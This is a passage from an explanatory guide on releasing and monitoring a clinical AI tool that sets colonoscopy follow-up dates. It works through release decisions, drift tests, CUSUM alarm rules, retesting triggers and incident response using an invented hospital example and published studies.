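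The researchers also presented the method to six experts for about ten minutes each and asked for their views. Most thought it covered the right people and stages, though one repeatedly called it too high-level. Three worried that assessors might make mistakes, for instance because they judged the same evidence differently. One of the three thought the consequences could be "quite severe". Some experts suggested changes for companies that use another firm's model, as the colonoscopy vendor does.

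This is early evidence that the method can uncover real problems, but the researchers applied it themselves and found the experts through their own contacts. They used their interviews about the first system to help design the matrix, and revised the interview questions before the second. They had no data on outcomes, so they could test only half of the method. They also didn't compare it with alternatives, so we don't know whether another method, or just talking to the same 11 people, would have found as much. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored a university centre that funded the work. Kim and colleagues say that a true test of effectiveness would follow organisations over several years and compare those that used the method with those that didn't.

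### Deciding whether to release

The hospital has more choices than yes or no.

| Decision | When it makes sense | What would lead to it here |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The tool has met every pass mark and no serious objection remains | The silent run finds no problem with laboratory results |
| Release with conditions | The risk is acceptable only while certain safeguards are in place | Dates are safe if they wait for the laboratory |
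| Limit | The evidence supports only part of the intended use | The tool passes at the main site but fails on dictated reports |
| Postpone | Someone can fix the fault or supply the missing evidence | The vendor needs two weeks to change the workflow |
| Abandon | The tool can't meet the pass marks, or solves the wrong problem | The tool fails its second and last attempt |

The vendor, the tester and the department that wants the tool should all present evidence, but none of them should decide whether to release it. The vendor and the department have reasons to want it released, and the tester isn't responsible for the patients. The hospital gives the decision to its medical director, who answers for patients' safety and has the authority to refuse. The head of patient safety, the endoscopy clinic's manager and a patient representative advise the director. If the director overrules an adviser's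 objection, the record includes the objection and the director's reason.

The director first postpones the release. The vendor changes the workflow so that no date goes to a clinician until the laboratory result is in, and any worrying result goes to a doctor, who sets the date by hand. The hospital runs the new workflow silently on 2,000 more reports and finds no date set without taking the result into account. The director then approves release with conditions.

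The assurance report has to state exactly what the director approved. The template from Kim and colleagues has fields for the date of the review and what it covered, but none for the system's version, the remaining risk or an expiry date, so the hospital adds them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | The tool, language model, coded guideline and settings that passed the second test, plus the new laboratory step |
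| Scope | Colonoscopy reports from the main site and the smaller clinic, except for patients with an inherited condition that raises their risk of bowel cancer |
| Conditions | Dates wait for laboratory results. Letters explain the reason for the date. Any change to the rules needs two signatures |
| Residual risk | Up to about five dates a week could be more than a year late, compared with about 15 when doctors worked alone. Clinicians may miss most of them |
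| Not known | Whether patients will keep their appointments, and whether fewer will develop cancer |
| Expiry | Twelve months after release, or earlier if one of the listed changes requires a new test |

The director signs the report and sends it to the clinicians who will use the tool, so they know how much checking the hospital expects of them. When the approval expires, the tool stops recommending dates unless the director has signed a new one.

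## Monitoring after release

The medical director has approved the colonoscopy tool for twelve months, and it now recommends dates for 1,000 patients a week. During the tests, specialists worked out the correct date for every report. Nobody does that now, so the tool could get worse without anyone at the hospital noticing. The director accepted a risk of up to about five late dates a week, and the hospital needs monitoring to detect when it can no longer safely assume the number is that low.

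### A signal for each harm

For every entry in its harm register, the hospital chooses something it can observe that would change if the harm became more common.

| Signal | What it can reveal | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists reread 100 random reports a week | Growths the tool overlooked or counted twice | Within a week | Rare errors, and anything the report doesn't mention |
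| Clinicians change a recommended date | Dates that look wrong to an experienced reader | The same day | Errors that clinicians don't notice |
| Patients complain or ask questions | Confusing letters, and dates that contradict what a doctor said | Days or weeks | Patients who trust the date or never open the letter |
| Patients miss appointments or develop cancer | Letters that patients ignored, and dates that were too late | Years | Wrong dates that happen to do no harm |
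| The mix of incoming reports changes | New templates, abbreviations or dictation software | The same day | New errors on familiar-looking reports |
| The log shows a change to the rules | Someone delaying examinations to shorten the waiting list | The same day | Pressure on clinicians to choose later dates themselves |
| The endoscopy clinic, a family doctor or the vendor reports a problem | Surges in bookings, and faults that other hospitals found | Weeks or months | Errors that nobody can see from the date alone |

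Only the specialists' review compares the tool's answers with correct ones soon enough for anyone to act on the results. The review takes five hours a week, at three minutes a report.

Outcomes matter most but arrive too late to be the main signal. If the tool sets a patient's return date at five years instead of three, the patient won't miss the correct date for three years, and by then the tool will have processed another 156,000 reports. A tool that works can also make its own records misleading. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Kim and colleagues in which successful models appeared to get worse because staff acted on their predictions and prevented the predicted outcome. Similarly, if a doctor removes a growth at an early examination and the patient never develops cancer, the early date may look unnecessary. If a vendor retrained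 the tool on such records, the tool could start setting later dates for similar patients.

The hospital could use a language model to check all 1,000 reports, but automated graders are bad at catching omissions, the error the hospital most fears. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fox and colleagues on eight designs of grader for medical notes. The graders were good at detecting added or altered facts, but barely better than chance at detecting missing ones. They improved somewhat when they had to check each fact in the source separately. The hospital's grader should therefore list every growth in the report and look for each one in the tool's findings. Specialists still need to read a random sample of the reports that the grader passes, to catch errors it missed.

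### When clinicians stop changing dates

Clinicians might change 40 dates a week when the tool is new and 10 a week six months later. The tool may have improved, or the clinicians may have stopped reading the reports, and the number of changes alone isn't enough to tell which.

The hospital can use the specialists' sample to tell which explanation is right. If the tool still overlooks growths as often as it did at release, it hasn't improved, so the clinicians are probably catching fewer of its mistakes. The hospital can confirm this by repeating its test with planted errors on the vendor's separate copy of the tool. Clinicians caught 18 of the 60 errors before release, so if they now catch only six, the hospital can rely on them even less than it thought.

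*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends tracking how long users take to respond as well as how often they override the system. A drop from 36 to 8 seconds per report would be a warning even if the number of changes stayed the same. More changes aren't necessarily a good sign, since 12 of the clinicians' 30 changes in the hospital's pilot replaced a correct date with a wrong one. Specialists should therefore also reread some of the reports whose dates clinicians have changed.

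### Kinds of drift and how to test for them

Drift is a change after release that makes earlier test results less valid. The change can be in the inputs, in what counts as a right answer, in the tool or in the people who use it, and each kind of change needs its own test.

| Kind of drift | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift: the inputs change | More reports come from the clinic that dictates free text | Compare this month's reports with those in the main test |
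| Concept drift: the same input needs a different answer | A new guideline shortens the interval for small growths | Have specialists work out fresh dates and compare error rates |
| Model change: the tool treats the same input differently | The model company updates its language model | Run the same 200 reference reports every week |
| User drift: people use the output differently | Clinicians accept dates without reading the reports | Repeat the planted-error test |

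*Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training chapter on AI and personal data, suggests two measures of data drift. One, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, suits quantities such as the length of a report. At each length, it compares the shares of old and new reports that are shorter, and it takes the largest gap. With 1,000 reports in each group, a gap of more than about six percentage points is significant at the 5% level. With 50,000 in each, even a one-point gap is significant, so a large hospital should look at the size of the gap as well as its significance.

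The population stability index suits categorical data. For each category, the hospital multiplies the change in the category's share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds the results. If dictated reports rise from 20% to 40% and other reports fall from 80% to 60%, the index is 0.20 × ln(0.40/0.20) + (−0.20) × ln(0.60/0.80), or about 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, values between 0.1 and 0.25 indicate a moderate change.

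The chapter names two algorithms for automatic alerts, ADWIN and DDM. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and discards the older part when its average differs too much from that of the newer part. DDM raises an alarm when the error rate rises well above its lowest level so far. The chapter says both work before anyone knows the right answers, but DDM needs those answers to measure the error rate.

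Monitoring a system's inputs can't replace checking its answers. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation in which a classifier's precision (the share of its positive results that were correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the monitors that worked without correct answers gave a reliable warning. A monitor that received the correct answers without delay raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When the answers arrived a month late, it raised no alarm within the simulated period of about five weeks.

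Monitoring average accuracy can also miss important changes in the data. El Arab and colleagues describe a study by Kore and colleagues in which the data changed in clinically meaningful ways without an obvious fall in overall performance.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

Dates more than a year late are too rare for the hospital to track week by week, so it tracks a more common error that can lead to them. It counts a failure when the tool overlooks a growth mentioned in the report, whether or not the date changes. In the second main test, this happened in 24 of the 1,200 reports (2%), and equally often at both sites. None of the 24 dates was more than a year late, because other findings in the same reports led to similar dates.

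*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends treating the search for a decline as a series of statistical tests. Suppose the failure rate doubles to 4%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of reports it has to review is

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

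where p₀ is the old rate of 0.02 and p₁ is the new rate of 0.04. The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% level (the hospital is looking only for a rise) and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The answer is about 390 reports, or roughly four weeks of reviews at 100 a week. During those four weeks the tool overlooks growths in about 80 more reports than it would have at the old rate.

This calculation uses a normal approximation, which slightly overstates the hospital's chance of detecting the doubling. Failures come in whole numbers, so an exact test on 400 reports would raise the alarm at 14 or more failures and would detect the doubling only about 73% of the time.

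The delay depends on how much of its specialists' time the hospital is willing to commit. Reviewing 200 reports a week would halve the delay but take ten hours of their time instead of five. Once the hospital suspects a problem, specialists can read 400 reports from the past month in 20 hours rather than wait for new ones.

### Avoiding constant false alarms

Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm, and people who keep investigating alarms and finding nothing will eventually stop investigating. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, weekly testing has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of producing at least one in a year. Even testing every four weeks has a 49% chance.

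A control chart makes false alarms rare by requiring stronger evidence. Its limit is usually three standard deviations above the normal failure rate. With a normal rate of 2% and 100 reports a week, the limit is 0.02 + 3√(0.02 × 0.98/100), or 6.2%, so an alarm requires at least seven failures in a week. However, the chart is slow to detect a modest decline in performance because it uses only one week's reports at a time.

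A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule accumulates evidence from week to week. Each week the hospital adds the number of failures to a running total and subtracts three, which is midway between the two expected at the old rate and the four expected at the new one. The total can't fall below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches five. If the tool failed on four reports a week for five weeks, no single week would look unusual, but the total would rise from zero to five and trigger the alarm.

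| Alarm rule, with 100 reports reviewed a week | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a rise to 4% | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more failures in a week (about the 5% level) | 20 weeks | 2.7 weeks | 54 |
| Control chart: seven or more in a week | 4.7 years | 9.4 weeks | 188 |
| CUSUM: running total of five | 4 years | 5.2 weeks | 104 |

The hospital chooses the CUSUM. It notices the decline much sooner than the control chart, for only slightly more false alarms.

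These figures assume that the old rate was 2%. With 24 failures in 1,200 reports, it could plausibly have been from 1.3% to 3.0%, and at 3% the CUSUM would give far more false alarms. The hospital should re-estimate the rate from its first three months of reviews, and someone outside the project should approve the new figure so that a real decline in performance doesn't become the baseline.

Reports are also harder in some weeks than in others. Risk-adjusted CUSUM charts, which were inspired by surgeons' results, track performance against what would be expected for the mix of cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose applying them to disagreements between clinicians and an automated grader. The hospital could adjust in the same way, expecting more failures in a week with many dictated reports.

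### Looking for rare, severe errors

Random sampling is a poor way to find late dates. Suppose the tool gives one late date a week. The specialists read a tenth of the reports, so on average they find one late date every ten weeks and miss nine. If the tool began giving three a week, they would need to review about 2,400 reports, which would take nearly six months, to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase.

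The hospital therefore runs simple checks on every report before the letter goes out. They flag a report if the laboratory received tissue from a patient for whom the tool lists no growths, if the tool recommended the longest interval the guideline allows, or if the word "polyp" appears in the closing remarks, where the tool overlooked one in its first test. Suppose the checks flag 50 reports a week, and these contain 80% of the late dates. By reading those 50, specialists would catch eight times as many late dates as they do in the random sample of 100.

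The hospital counts the flagged reports separately, as the testing firm did with the awkward cases in the main test. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise this too, and recommend continuing to review random unflagged cases to measure how much the checks miss. The hospital also investigates any late date that the tool caused as an incident, without waiting for a statistical pattern, because a single example may reveal a fault that affects many patients.

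### When to test again

IMDA's Starter Kit names three occasions for retesting. The hospital adds a fourth, for changes that its supplier makes.

| Retest trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| A scheduled review, more often where information changes quickly | A small, targeted part of the original test, expanded if something important has changed |
| Feedback from users about situations the tests didn't cover | New cases that cover those situations |
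| A significant change to the application, such as a new feature, model, set of instructions or link to another system | The original tests again, to see whether the change affected safety |
| A supplier's change to the underlying model, announced or not | The reference reports at once, then the main test before the new version reaches patients |

IMDA already counts a new language model as a significant change, but a hospital can act on that only if it knows about the change. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that when a supplier updates an automated grader, the result is a new version even if the product keeps its name. The same is true of the colonoscopy tool. The vendor has agreed by contract to notify the hospital of changes, but it may not be told of them itself, so the weekly run of reference reports is a useful backup. The reports never change, so any difference in the results beyond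 the tool's usual variation between runs must come from the tool.

Repeating the original tests is a good way to compare two versions, but to show that the new version is safe, the hospital needs 1,200 new reports, as it did after the vendor's first repair. It also needs 60 hours of specialists' time. Monthly updates from the model company would take 720 hours a year. The hospital might reasonably accept two updates a year and ask the vendor to keep the old version running in between.

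### Responding to an alarm

The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends a named steward for each model, a safety board, and a plan for escalating from pausing the model, to recalibrating it, to retiring it. The hospital writes its own version before release.

| Response | When | Who decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The CUSUM sounds, the inputs change sharply, or the tool causes a late date | The tool's named owner | Specialists read 400 recent reports within a week |
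| Restrict | The tool does worse than expected on one kind of report | The head of patient safety | Clinicians work out those dates by hand |
| Suspend | Late dates may be as common as before the tool, or the hospital can't tell who is affected | The head of patient safety or the manager on duty | Clinicians work out every date by hand |
| Retire | The vendor can't repair the fault, or the tool no longer helps | The medical director | The hospital stops using the tool |

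The manager on duty can suspend the tool at night without asking anyone, but only the medical director can restart it. An unnecessary suspension wastes some staff time, while a premature restart could harm patients.

Suspending the tool works only if people are available to do its job. Working out 1,000 dates by hand takes 50 hours a week, and the hospital has set aside ten hours for checking the tool's dates. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend verifying the fallback before release when an automated check acts as a safeguard. The hospital does the same with its clinicians, who work without the tool for a day while it counts the dates they complete.

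Suppose the CUSUM chart signals an alarm in the 20th week. Specialists read 400 recent reports and find 16 failures, six among the 320 from the main site and ten among the 80 from the smaller clinic. The main site's rate is still about 2%, but the clinic's has risen to about 12%. The tool's answers to the reference reports haven't changed, so the tool probably hasn't either. But the clinic's reports have become shorter, and a clerk there recalls that the clinic switched to new dictation software five weeks ago. The software runs separate findings together into one sentence, and the tool reads only the first finding.

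The head of patient safety restricts the tool to the main site. The hospital tells its clinicians, the booking staff, the vendor and, where the law requires it, the regulator. Specialists then reread the 1,000 reports the clinic has produced since the switch and send corrected letters to patients and their family doctors. The affected examinations are still years away, so nobody has missed one yet. The hospital can identify these patients because it logs the details of every recommendation. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes similar records for hospital scans, which include the input, output, time, model version and clinician's response for every result.

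*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that excessive retraining can destabilise a model, while updating it too rarely lets its performance decay. The vendor might want to retrain the model immediately, but changing a setting in the dictation software may be enough. Whichever repair the hospital chooses, it has to test the clinic's reports again.

The hospital adds the new cause to its harm register and makes new dictation software a trigger for retesting. It adds the ten misread reports to the weekly reference set and will include fresh reports from the new software in the next main test. It also starts to count failures at the clinic separately. If it had done so from the start, an alarm set at three failures among the 40 clinic reports sampled over two weeks would have had about an 87% chance of catching this fault and would rarely have gone off by chance.

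### How organisations monitor AI in practice

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care routinely checks whether each AI system is running properly, remains accurate and still benefits clinicians and patients. Each monitoring plan states what will be measured, when someone will review the measurements, who must act if they change and what that person should do. Keyes and colleagues warn that the cost is a problem for health systems with fewer resources, and that monitoring is hard to fit into organisations where people disagree about what success means.

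Many hospitals do much less. The health-technology office of the US health department (ASTP, 2025) reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most of them monitored or evaluated it afterwards, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a figure of 58.1% for hospitals that monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and adds that most of these had no continuous drift detection.

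*From Algorithm to Bedside* is bleaker, saying that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a hospital counts as monitoring AI even if it monitors only one of its 20 models.

Responsibility is often divided too. Three-quarters of the hospitals in ASTP's survey said that several groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. This may bring in more expertise, but it can also lead each group to assume that another is monitoring the tool. Developers and hospitals can make the same assumption about each other. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and stability while hospitals track safety in their own workflows, and notes that keeping data in separate organisations may limit what either can learn. In the invented incident, the vendor would have seen no change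 in its tool, and the clinic would have noticed only some new software.

Published evidence about monitoring is thin. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies that met their criteria, few of which monitored an AI system in live use. Their review excluded companies' and regulators' own reports, which may contain more evidence. Most of the 18 studies came from high-income countries, and radiology was the most common field. All the studies of language models tested them before deployment. One of the more thorough live examples was a 2023 study by Thomas and colleagues, in which senior doctors reviewed cases a second time and the team investigated what the software had missed.

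*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), covers monitoring beyond hospitals. It draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with more than 200 participants from government, industry and universities. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, compliance, and large-scale effects. How people interact with AI took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected it.

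Participants described many of the same difficulties as the colonoscopy hospital had. They lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, didn't know where to set alarm thresholds, and struggled to keep up with suppliers' releases. Some said automated requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, attract replies mainly from unhappy users. Others said it was unclear what to do once monitoring had found something. The report records what practitioners find difficult and doesn't test any solutions. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* also lists which measurements should trigger action as a question researchers still have to answer. The hospital's choice to set its alarm at a running total of five is therefore a judgement about how much delay and how many false alarms are acceptable, and another hospital could defend a different threshold.

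### Should an alarm change what the hospital may do?

In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026) argues that most AI governance only describes how a system behaves, through dashboards and periodic reviews, and that assurance should also determine whether the organisation may keep using it. Alsayed proposes turning test results into formal states that allow, restrict or stop deployment. The paper evaluates the framework on facial recognition and only discusses healthcare. Alsayed works for a company that sells AI assurance.

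The criticism fairly describes common practice, given what NIST's participants said about not knowing how to respond. It is less fair to the best monitoring. Keyes and colleagues built Stanford's framework around specific actions to take when a system fails, so the difference there is mostly in vocabulary.

There is also a good argument against letting alarms change permissions automatically. Suppose the hospital tested every week at the 5% level and suspended the tool for two weeks after each alarm. It would have two or three false alarms a year, and clinicians would have to work out about 5,300 dates by hand. At their old rate of 15 late dates in every 1,000, about 79 of these would be late, compared with at most about 26 if the tool had kept running. The automatic suspensions would therefore give at least 50 more patients a late date.

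DNV, a Norwegian company that sells assurance, suggests a more selective approach in *AssuranceOps*. It recommends reviewing the argument for a system's safety whenever the system changes or someone detects a problem, and checking which evidence is still valid. In the hospital's incident, the clinic's 600 test reports came from the old dictation software, so they no longer support the claim that the tool is safe there. The 600 from the main site are still valid, so the hospital can keep using the tool there and retest only the clinic's reports, which takes 30 hours instead of 60.

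*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) proposes "sunset" clauses where monitoring is impossible. Under these clauses, permission expires after a short time unless someone validates the system again. The hospital adapts this idea to its alarms. After an alarm, the tool keeps running, and its owner has ten working days to finish the investigation and report to the head of patient safety. If the owner misses that deadline, the tool stops recommending dates until the report arrives and the medical director agrees to restart it.
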